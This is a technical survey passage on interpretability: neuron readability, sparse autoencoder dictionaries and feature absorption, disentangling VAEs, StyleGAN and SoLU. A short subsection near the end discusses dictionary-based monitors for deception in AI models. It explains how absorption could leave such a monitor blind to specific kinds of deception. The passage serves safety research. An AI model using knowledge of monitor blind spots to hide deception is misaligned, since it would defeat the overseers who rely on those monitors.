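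In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without training anything. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons usually beat keyword and similarity searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activity steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods do. This difference between detection and steering would make sense if neurons have clear effects but unspecific triggers, as the John neuron does, because detection needs a specific trigger while steering uses only the output.

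### Facts spread over readable neurons

Even if most neurons are readable, a model may spread each piece of knowledge over many of them. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. However, these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

Even if each neuron has one meaning, a model can represent a fact or object across several neurons. For example, it could store a fact about a city as a pattern over neurons for its country, language and industries. This would explain why removing one neuron rarely destroys a fact, since the others are enough to produce the same answer. An ablation study that tested only one neuron at a time would then find little effect.

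Such patterns might also remove one reason for superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, considers how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. Combinations of neurons offer plenty of room, since there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 1,000, although facts with heavily overlapping sets would interfere with one another. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. If both used it, she argues, interference would add too much noise, and the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. She also cites a result from a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into parts, in which the feed-forward layers had fewer active parts than neurons.

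This is an argument about what an efficient network should do, and the neurons for compound terms are evidence against it because they behaved as superposition predicts. But Gurnee and colleagues identified those neurons by their inputs. If the neurons' output vectors also combine unrelated word sequences, the neurons are a real exception to the pattern that Shone and Dunlap found. If each vector instead promotes one thing that the sequences share, as in the case of John, the neurons are less mixed than they looked.

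## Learned dictionaries of features and the trouble with nested concepts

Linsefors's doubts about superposition do not extend to the residual stream. In theory, this stream has no privileged basis, so researchers have little reason to interpret its coordinates one at a time. Instead, they usually use sparse autoencoders to look for feature directions, without knowing how many there are or where they point.

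### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activity x of one layer of a larger model. It learns a dictionary in which each entry has a detector and a direction. The detector of entry i computes

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the directions vᵢ, each multiplied by its entry's activation:

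x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so many combinations of entries can rebuild the same x. Training chooses among them by minimising the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which keeps most activations at zero for any one input. The penalty multiplies each activation by ‖vᵢ‖, the length of its direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every length.

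This loss does not depend on the layer's own axes, because rotating the layer's activity together with all the detectors and directions changes neither term. A successful dictionary would therefore show that the layer represents separate features along separate directions, with few active at a time, even if no single unit corresponds to any of them.

Bricken and colleagues had used the method on a small one-layer model, where they found entries for Arabic script and DNA sequences. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, training three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model.

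| Entries | Share that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the dictionaries only on text. Some responded both to abstract discussions of security flaws and to code that contained them. Rarer concepts had their own entries only in larger dictionaries.

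The team also changed the activations of entries, and the model's behaviour changed in ways that fitted the entries' descriptions. This is better evidence than a list of top examples because it shows that the direction affects the output. To check the descriptions, the team had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated an entry matched its description. These ratings test whether the concept is present when the entry fires, but they can't detect when an entry misses instances of its concept, as often happens with nested concepts. Templeton and colleagues called their set of features incomplete and said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

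### How language models represent nested kinds

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a precise account of how a model represents categories within categories. They start from the idea that moving along a concept's direction should change the probability of that concept and nothing else. Steering a model from "mammal" to "bird" should not make it less likely to mention an animal. The difference between the two vectors must then be at right angles to the vector for "animal", and by the same reasoning

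v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0.

So a mammal's vector is the animal vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. The team estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in the models Gemma and LLaMA-3. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones. In a talk on the work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also reported that similarities between the vectors in Gemma-2B reflect how close the concepts are in WordNet.

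The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same geometry for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random objects, and for word vectors from an untrained model. Park and colleagues rescale the space before they measure angles, so that the vocabulary's vectors spread evenly in all directions, which pushes them towards right angles. Suppose three words have perpendicular vectors p, q and r of length 1, and take their average, g, as the vector for their category. Then g·p = 1/3 and g·g = 1/3, so g·(p − g) = 0. Any three such words therefore pass the test for a category and its member, whatever they mean. Real models have more words than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. But in 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma-2B, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 0.02. Nested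 categories also share member words, which would make the categories' vectors similar even if the model had learned nothing about categories.

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) predict more specifically that embeddings spread words most along broad contrasts and less along fine ones. They observed that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. For example, suppose the words are "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", and the score is 1 for a word with itself, 0.3 for two animals or two plants, and 0.1 for an animal with a plant. The strength of a contrast between two groups is a word's total score with its own group, including itself, minus its total score with the other group. Animals against plants gives 1 +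 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.1, while bird against fish gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so an embedding built from these scores spreads the words more between animals and plants than between bird and fish.

Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from coarse to fine, holds for regular trees in general. They also found it in word2vec, an early method that learns word vectors from which words occur together, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Random vectors would not be expected to show it. The category hierarchy is therefore real, but it emerges from pairwise word statistics, so a model can acquire it without a special mechanism for categories. The "bird against fish" and "flower against tree" directions are equally strong, so any rotation of the two fits the scores just as well, and the statistics alone do not determine a separate axis for each split.

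*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method applies only to the vectors at the model's output and to concepts that fit in one token, so it can't handle "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. The paper's own method learns a linear map from a concept's representation in an earlier layer to that of its parent category in a later one.

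### Why a flat dictionary merges them

Suppose a layer represents "animal" along a unit vector a, and what distinguishes dogs from other animals along a perpendicular unit vector d. Text about a cat produces the activation a, and text about a dog produces a + d. A dictionary can have one entry for a and one for d, or one for a and one for the merged direction (a + d)/√2.

| Text about | Separate: "animal", "dog" | Penalty | Merged: "animal", "animal and dog" | Penalty |
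|---|---|---|---|---|
| another animal | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| a dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activity exactly, but training favours the merged one because its penalty is lower. Its first entry, however, now means "any animal except a dog". In the work of Dorrell and colleagues, the most efficient linear code for nested factors used the same combination, for a different reason.

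The merged dictionary works only because dogs are always animals. If the dog feature d ever occurred without the animal feature a, representing it would require subtracting the animal entry from the merged one, which is impossible because activations can't be negative.

Training can also reach the merged solution gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a family of dictionaries in which a share s of the animal direction moves into the dog entry, while the animal entry's activation for dogs falls to 1 − s. Reconstruction stays perfect for every value of s. Under the penalty above, the total for a dog is (1 − s) + √(1 + s²), which falls steadily from 2 at the start to 1.62 halfway and 1.41 at the end, so gradient descent has no barrier to cross. Shi and colleagues caution that this covers one family of solutions and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary merges.

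### Splitting and absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things that can happen to a general concept. Splitting occurs when one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one, as "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Absorption occurs when an entry appears to track the general concept but does not activate in some cases where the concept applies, because a more specific entry represents the general direction in those cases.

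Splitting is often harmless. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had an entry for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a researcher can use both. But splitting doesn't prove that the model makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data with two clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two entries, so the training objective can reward distinctions that aren't in the data.

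Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues first produced it with four artificial features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader one, the entry for the broader feature did not activate if the narrower one was present. The autoencoder still perfectly recovered the other two, independent features.

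They then looked for the same pattern in dictionaries learned from real models, using the first letter of a word as the general concept. The word "short" always starts with S, so the concept "short" is nested inside "starts with S". One entry in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B looked like a good detector of words starting with S, but it didn't fire for "short", while a separate entry for that word did. The "short" entry's direction was only about a fifth as similar as the main entry's to the direction that a linear probe used for S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

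Ablation confirmed this. Switching off the "short" entry cut the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other entry changed it by as much as 0.5. If the team removed the part of the "short" entry that pointed along the probe's direction before switching the entry off, there was no longer a significant effect. The model had therefore represented the letter in a way that a linear probe could read, and the fault lay in how the dictionary had divided up the activity.

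To measure how often this happens, the team counted the words that the probe classified correctly but all the letter's main entries missed, provided that one other entry clearly had the largest effect on the answer. The average rate reached about 35% in some dictionaries. It was higher in larger and sparser ones, which makes sense because a larger dictionary has room for more specific entries, and each can add another exception to the general one. The rates depend on thresholds that the team set by hand, and they cover only spelling. They are probably too low even for that task, since the measure ignores cases in which several entries share the absorbed direction. The measure stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

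A specific dictionary entry can still be made up of simpler parts. Chanin and colleagues mention an entry for "Einstein" that a second autoencoder, trained on the directions of the first, split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Shi and colleagues report that in one dictionary for GPT-2, about four such parts per entry explained 55% of the variance among 49,152 directions. The "Einstein" entry is readable, but it isn't a factor in the strict sense, because a factor should vary on its own and "Einstein" can't vary independently of "physicist".

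### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

If nesting is the problem, one response is to impose a hierarchy on the dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reviews several such designs.

The Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each dictionary must reconstruct the layer's activity using only its own entries. Suppose the innermost dictionary has an animal entry but no dog entry. When the text is about a dog, its lowest possible squared error is 1, which it reaches by activating the animal entry. If that entry stays inactive, the error is 2. Absorption would still save 0.59 in the penalty, but if λ is small, the extra error outweighs the saving. On synthetic trees of features, where ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parents, this design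 reduced absorption.

With the nested design, a dog activates two entries again, so the dictionary loses the saving that made merging attractive and needs more active entries or has more error. The inner dictionaries are also small, and Shi and colleagues note that dictionaries with too few entries tend to blend correlated features, which researchers call hedging. If a fifth of the animals in the example are dogs, the single direction with the smallest squared error leans about 13 degrees from "animal" towards "dog". The design therefore removes some absorption but risks blending features at the top of the hierarchy. Shi and colleagues add that the designers impose the nesting, so finding it in the dictionary isn't evidence that the model uses it.

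Costa and colleagues changed the detectors instead. Their autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which picks the entry that best fits the activity, subtracts its contribution, and searches again in what is left. After it subtracts "animal" from a + d, only d remains, so entries at different levels aren't matched to the same part of the activity. In tests on synthetic hierarchies, this autoencoder captured structure that flat autoencoders missed. The drawback is that each step depends on the one before, whereas an ordinary autoencoder computes all its activations at once. Matching pursuit alone also doesn't prevent merging. If the dictionary already contains the merged entry, matching pursuit picks it first, because it fits a dog better than "animal" does, by 1.41 to 1.

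Other designs from 2025 and 2026 represent the hierarchy explicitly. Muchane and colleagues built semantic levels into the architecture. Luo and colleagues trained entries and the links between parents and children together, which gives a forest of small trees. Cao and colleagues arranged the entries in one tree and argued that a link in it isn't semantic just because the parent fires whenever the child does. An entry for English text might fire every time an entry for cricket scores does, though cricket isn't a kind of English. They therefore added a condition on how parent and child reconstruct the activity.

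Trees fit some concepts badly because they allow each concept only one parent. "Short", for example, is a word that starts with S, an adjective and a word about length. WordNet has the same problem, so Nava and Wyart had to choose one parent for each noun before they could test their theory. A designer who imposes a tree has to choose which of a concept's general properties will be its parent, and the others can still be absorbed.

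### A test with known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so a dictionary cannot be checked against them. Plascencia ran a test, specified in a research agenda by Lionel Levine, in which the true features are known. It uses 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. About eight are active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. The features form 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs are nested, meaning that the second feature can occur only when the first does. The test is meant to find how large that fraction can get before the dictionary merges features instead of recovering them.

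An autoencoder counts as recovering the features if each feature has its own entry with a cosine of at least 0.95 (an angle of at most about 18 degrees). An entry counts as merged if it closely matches a combination of two features. Plascencia trained 20 autoencoders from different random starts in each of ten settings, for a total of 200. None recovered all the features, and none contained a merged entry. The table shows four of the settings.

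| Entries | Nested pairs | λ | Features recovered | Median cosine of the best match | Density of the code relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.01 | 0% | 0.58 | 15 times |
| 256 | half | 0.003 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 19 times |
| 256 | all | 0.01 | 0% | 0.47 | 28 times |
| 512 | half | 0.001 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 10 times |

The reconstructions were still nearly perfect. With no nesting, almost half of the 256 entries were active at a time, compared with only eight true features. Activity in 64 dimensions is easy to rebuild from 120 directions, whether or not any of them is a true feature. The entries did move towards the true features, since the best of 256 random directions would have a median cosine of only about 0.34, but they stopped well short of matching them. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase and concludes that good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary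 has recovered the true features. Plascencia also writes in the paper's conclusion that every entry was far from every true feature, which overstates the result, because at least one feature was matched in 44 of the 200 runs.

Under-training doesn't explain the failure. Doubling the training changed almost nothing in the setting with the best alignment among the 256-entry dictionaries. Another 3,300 runs, using a more common training procedure, covered all 165 settings in the original plan, and again none produced a full recovery or a merger. A shortage of dimensions doesn't obviously explain the failure either. The test had 64 dimensions, while Klindt and colleagues' estimate, K log(N/K), gives about 28, up to a constant factor, for K = 8 active features out of N = 256.

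The test is weak evidence about nesting, however, because the autoencoders failed even when no pairs were nested. Absorption can occur only when dictionary entries roughly match the features, and hardly any did. Nesting a pair also makes its second feature 32 times rarer, so the test can't separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity. Plascencia ran the exact protocol in only ten of the 165 settings, and used one random set of directions and the plainest kind of autoencoder, without later refinements. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active entries out of millions, a far sparser code than the diffuse one in this test. Running the hierarchical designs on the same data would take little compute and would show whether they recover features or only improve dictionaries that already roughly match them.

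### Whether the entries belong to the network

If a dictionary lists a network's own features, two dictionaries trained on the same layer should list the same ones. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. Leask and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found closer agreement between two dictionaries of 3,072 entries each: 94% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

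That threshold is too lenient for nested concepts. The merged entry in the example has a cosine of 0.71 with both "animal" and "dog", so two dictionaries could pass as equivalent even if one separates the concepts and the other merges them.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data while keeping the model and the type of autoencoder fixed. For Gemma-2-2B, they compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. With five million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of the smaller run's features had a strict match there. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Too little data may explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries, though most features still had no strict match at 50 million tokens. More data also didn't consistently reduce absorption.

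Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found that the dictionary entries that reappear across random seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable entries have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but together they cover much the same subspace in each run. This is the rotation problem again, confined to part of the layer. The data determine the subspace but not the axes within it, so the axes differ between runs. The stable entries are therefore good candidates for features of the network, while a description of an unstable entry may apply only to the dictionary it came from.

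The other doubt is whether readable entries need a trained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each entry from examples, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

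This last control suggests that readable entries can come from the words themselves. Words are sparse and meaningful before any network processes them, and a random network still turns the same word into roughly the same activity. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth, while entries in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of learned features, but the results from random networks don't explain an entry that responds to one idea in several languages and in pictures.

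A related control uses a trained network but keeps the dictionary's directions close to their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that descriptions of this dictionary's entries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. These nearly random dictionaries also did as well as trained ones on one test of editing a model's knowledge, so intervention tests need a random baseline too. But dictionaries with frozen directions did much worse than trained ones on a different test, which required controlling a specific circuit with few entries.

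Some of what a network represents may not fit a list of directions. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A dictionary can only cover such a circle with several entries, each for part of it, so each entry may be readable without representing the whole factor, the day of the week.

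### From complete explanation to monitoring

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, announced a change in priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a year earlier that it was making a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

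Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems, and recent incidents have required investigations into why a model acted as it did. This judgement about what is useful now leaves open whether networks have separate features, but it changes which faults in a dictionary matter most. A monitor for deception can work even if dictionary entries differ between seeds, as long as the set it uses detects deception reliably. Absorption is more dangerous, because an entry that seems to track deception in general could fail to activate on exactly those kinds of deception that have their own entries.

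## Networks built or trained to separate their features

Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for separate features in a trained network. Others have tried to build or train networks that separate their own features. Some of them penalise the amount of information in a layer's code, some assign different kinds of factor to different layers, and some limit how many units or connections the network can use.

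### The β-VAE penalty

The best-known penalty is that of the β-VAE, one of the methods in Locatello's large comparison. For each image x, its encoder gives every unit i a mean μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ. The unit's value zᵢ is the mean plus random noise of that size, and a decoder reconstructs the image from these values. Training maximises the average of

log p(x|z) − β Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²).

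The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the code for this image is from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A unit with mean 0 and noise level 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information. For a unit to carry information, its mean must differ between images or its noise must shrink, and both raise the KL term. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, therefore treat each unit as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the information it transmits. An ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) has β = 1, and a higher β increases the penalty for transmitting information.

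When training heavily penalizes the information in a code, the codes of different images overlap and the decoder sometimes confuses them. Confusing images that look alike does the least harm, so the network places similar images close together. This alone wouldn't stop the axes from rotating. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the axes align with the factors because some factors help reconstruction more than others. Misplacing a shape by a few pixels makes the reconstruction badly wrong, for example, so position needs a more precise code than size. Because each unit has its own independent noise, the network can vary precision only from unit to unit.

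Giving each factor its own unit lowers the penalty only when the factors need different signal-to-noise ratios. At the best scaling, a unit whose signal has r times the variance of its noise adds a penalty of ½ ln(1 + r). Suppose one factor needs r = 99 and another needs r = 3. With a unit for each, the total penalty is ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 4, or about 3.0 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both units have r = 51, and the penalty for the same information rises to about 3.95 nats. But if both factors need r = 99, the penalty is 4.6 nats for either code. The argument therefore gives no reason to separate horizontal from vertical position, which matter equally for reconstruction. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, found that units very often lined up with these two factors anyway, though they noted that nothing guarantees it.

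This explanation relies more on noise and reconstruction than on statistical independence. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) likewise argues that a preference for independent units does not fully explain why VAEs tend to disentangle. It also shows how the method can work despite Locatello's theorem, because it assumes that the true factors differ in their effect on the pixels.

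### Results on simple shapes

Higgins and colleagues tested the method on 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in position, size and rotation. To score a code, they took pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and differed in the others. They averaged the difference in each unit over many pairs, and a linear classifier then predicted the shared factor from these averages.

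| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, a network trained with some knowledge of the factors | 99.3% |
| β-VAE with β = 4 | 99.2% |
| First ten principal components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN, another unsupervised method | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

The β-VAE scored much higher than the ordinary VAE, but a representation can score well without having a separate unit for each factor. Principal components scored 84.9%, although the paper notes that they do not generally line up with the factors. The β-VAE had one unit each for horizontal position, vertical position and size. Two more units together encoded rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine, and the paper identifies no unit for shape.

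The main drawback is blurry reconstructions. The network can also drop factors that change only a few pixels. Raising β helps only up to a point, because a code with too little capacity for all the factors mixes them. The best β varies with the data and the size of the code, so researchers have to find it with labels or by looking at how each unit changes the picture.

Burgess and colleagues reduced the blur in reconstructions by letting the code's capacity grow during training. They replaced the fixed penalty with γ|KL − C| and slowly raised the target C from 0 to 25 nats. To see how a network would use this capacity, they first gave a simplified model the true factors and trained it to set how precisely to transmit each one. Below about 5 nats, it transmitted only position. It added size from about 6 nats, then shape and rotation. A β-VAE trained with the same schedule had separate units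 for position, size, rotation and colour and gave sharp reconstructions, although the team judged this from pictures, without a score.

Researchers are still developing the penalty approach. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines a capacity target with a separate penalty on dependence between units. *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) drops the requirement of one unit per factor, because a factor such as colour has several dimensions. The network learns which units belong together, and its designers set only the maximum number of groups.

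### Why stacked codes need not form a hierarchy

The β-VAE's code is a flat list. A hierarchical VAE stacks several codes, each setting the probabilities for the one below it, and the bottom code, z₁, sets the probabilities for the image. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) showed in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* that training can succeed completely without producing the hierarchy one might expect, in which the top code represents objects and the lower codes represent parts and textures.

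Their proof assumes a perfectly trained model, whose images follow the same distribution as the data and whose encoder gives the exact probabilities of the codes for each image. A chain starts with an image, samples its bottom code, generates a new image from that code alone, and repeats the process with the new image. If this chain can reach every possible image, it eventually produces images with the same frequencies as the data. The bottom code is therefore enough to generate the data, and the higher codes are redundant.

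In a three-layer model trained on handwritten digits, the chain that used only the bottom code produced digits about as good as those from the full model. But resampling the random noise in one layer at a time showed that nearly all the variation came from the top layer. The two results are compatible, because whatever the top code determines must pass through the bottom code to reach the image. The factors were not divided among the layers in either case.

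Zhao and colleagues also objected to the usual choice of a Gaussian distribution for each code given the code above it. A Gaussian has a single peak, but the parts of one kind of object may come in several distinct arrangements. A more flexible distribution would address this objection but not the redundancy proof.

Image classifiers avoid these problems partly because they can discard information. When Zhao and colleagues scrambled the parts of a face, a commercial classifier still labeled the picture a face with 93% confidence. A network that generates a face must encode where the eyes are. The hierarchy that emerges in classifiers is therefore a poor guide to what stacking will do in a generator.

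### The ladder and its layers

Zhao and colleagues proposed the variational ladder autoencoder in place of the stack. Its codes z₁ to z_L are independent, but each connects to the image through a different number of layers. The encoder computes z₁ from its first layer and z_L from its last. The decoder starts from z_L and adds the other codes in later layers. They assumed that more abstract factors take more computation to extract and to draw, so they expected the deeper codes to capture them.

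| Images | Shallowest code | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Stroke width | Width and tilt | Mostly which digit | – |
| House numbers | Colour | Shape of the digit | Which digit | General structure |
| Celebrity faces | Colour of the surroundings | Skin and hair colour | Identity | Pose and general structure |

The descriptions come from looking at generated pictures, but the division is clear, and training used no labels. Each layer has several units, so a division between layers doesn't establish that single units track single factors. The order also differs from the usual idea of abstraction, since a face's pose is represented in a higher layer than the person's identity. The layers sort factors by how much computation they need, so they don't form a hierarchy of parts or of kinds.

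Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, trained the ladder one code at a time, beginning with the deepest. They compared it with an ordinary ladder and a flat β-VAE, all with the same number of units and training steps. One score penalized splitting a factor over several units, and another penalized combining several factors in one unit. The ordinary ladder beat the β-VAE on both scores at most settings of β, and the progressive version clearly beat both models. Its advantage was smaller on a third, more lenient score. Each result was the average of the three best runs out of three to five, which overstates the performance of all the methods if runs vary as much as Locatello's did.

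In a set of artificial 3D scenes, the deepest code at first mixed most of the factors together. When the next code became available, shape and rotation moved into it. The information in the deepest code fell from 10.59 to 6.94 nats, while the information in the new code rose from 0.02 to 5.98 nats. The table shows the final amounts. The overlap is the sum of the information in each of the three codes minus the information in all three together.

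| Images and training | Deepest | Middle | Shallowest | Together | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes, all at once | 4.41 | 4.69 | 5.01 | 12.75 | 1.36 |
| 3D scenes, progressive | 6.94 | 6.07 | 0.00 | 13.02 | about 0 |
| Digits, all at once | 8.28 | 8.89 | 7.86 | 11.04 | 13.99 |
| Digits, progressive | 9.83 | 8.24 | 6.28 | 10.93 | 13.42 |

Progressive training removed the overlap for the scenes but hardly reduced it for the digits. The overlap measure is less informative for digits, because about 11 nats are enough to tell 60,000 training images apart. Once one code identifies the image, other codes cannot add to the total information, so codes that each describe the digit in detail will overlap.

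Progressive training is unstable, and none of the runs succeeded without extra measures. Li and colleagues raised the success rate to 87% by blending in new parts gradually and lightly constraining the codes not yet in use.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the layers. In the 3D scenes, the deepest code held the colours of the object, wall and floor, whereas in Zhao's faces and house numbers the shallowest code held colour. This suggests that progressive training puts whatever most improves the reconstruction into the first code available, much as Burgess's model used its first nats to encode position. If so, a flat code whose capacity grows during training might improve nearly as much. Li and colleagues compared their network with a flat one that gained units during training, and the flat one did worse. But the flat network's designers had meant the added units for minor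 details and had constrained training accordingly, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

### Layered control in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), applies hierarchy to realistic pictures. In a generative adversarial network like this one, a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. A mapping network turns random numbers z into a style code w. The generator starts from a fixed learned pattern and uses w at every layer to adjust the strength of that layer's features. Separate random noise supplies small details. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) describes how attributes such as identity and pose separate from details such as freckles without labels.

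A user can combine the coarse features of one picture with the fine features of another by giving their styles to different layers. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) attributes this control partly to the architecture and partly to a training technique called style mixing, in which some layers receive one random style and the others receive another. *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021) explains that this prevents the generator from relying on a correlation between the styles of neighbouring layers. Style mixing works somewhat like supervision without labels, because it trains the generator to make convincing pictures from coarse and fine styles chosen independently.

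StyleGAN's layered styles separate levels of detail in the picture. The StyleGAN paper also compared the input code z with w, the style code that the mapping network produces from it. It measured how much the picture changes along a straight line between two codes, and found much less total change in w than in z for a generator with noise inputs. This indicates that w is more nearly linear, but rotating w would leave the measurement the same, so it can't show whether individual coordinates of w match separate features. The mapping network also improved generators without layered styles, so this part of the gain doesn't depend on hierarchy.

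More recent designs address nested factors, such as an animal's breed. *Enhancing Visual In-Context Learning by Multi-Faceted Fusion* (2026) mentions models in which a parent's value determines whether a factor is active, and says that hierarchical designs separate factors at several levels better than flat ones. *Digging Deeper* (2026) applies the same rule to a learned dictionary, where a more specific entry can contribute only while its parent is active. These methods are hard to compare because each comes with its own criteria, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) points out for dictionaries.

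### Neurons that compete

Sparsity can also be part of the network itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinear function in a language model's feed-forward blocks to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax raises e to the power of each neuron's input and divides by the total, which gives the neurons shares that add up to 1. Each neuron then outputs its input multiplied by its share. Suppose four neurons receive the inputs 4, 0, 0 and 0. The first gets a share of 0.95 and outputs 3.8. If all four receive 2 instead, the input vector has the same length, but each neuron gets a share of 0.25 and outputs 0.5. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

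In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models. At first, the modified models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this disadvantage by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size.

But this step may also undo part of the effect, because the normalisation can enlarge a feature that is spread over many neurons after SoLU has shrunk it. The softmax total cancels out, so the later layers receive the same values as if each neuron had computed x·eˣ without any competition. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was representing some features with small activations, which made them even harder to interpret than before. The people in the tests saw the activations before the normalisation,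 so the 60% doesn't count such features.

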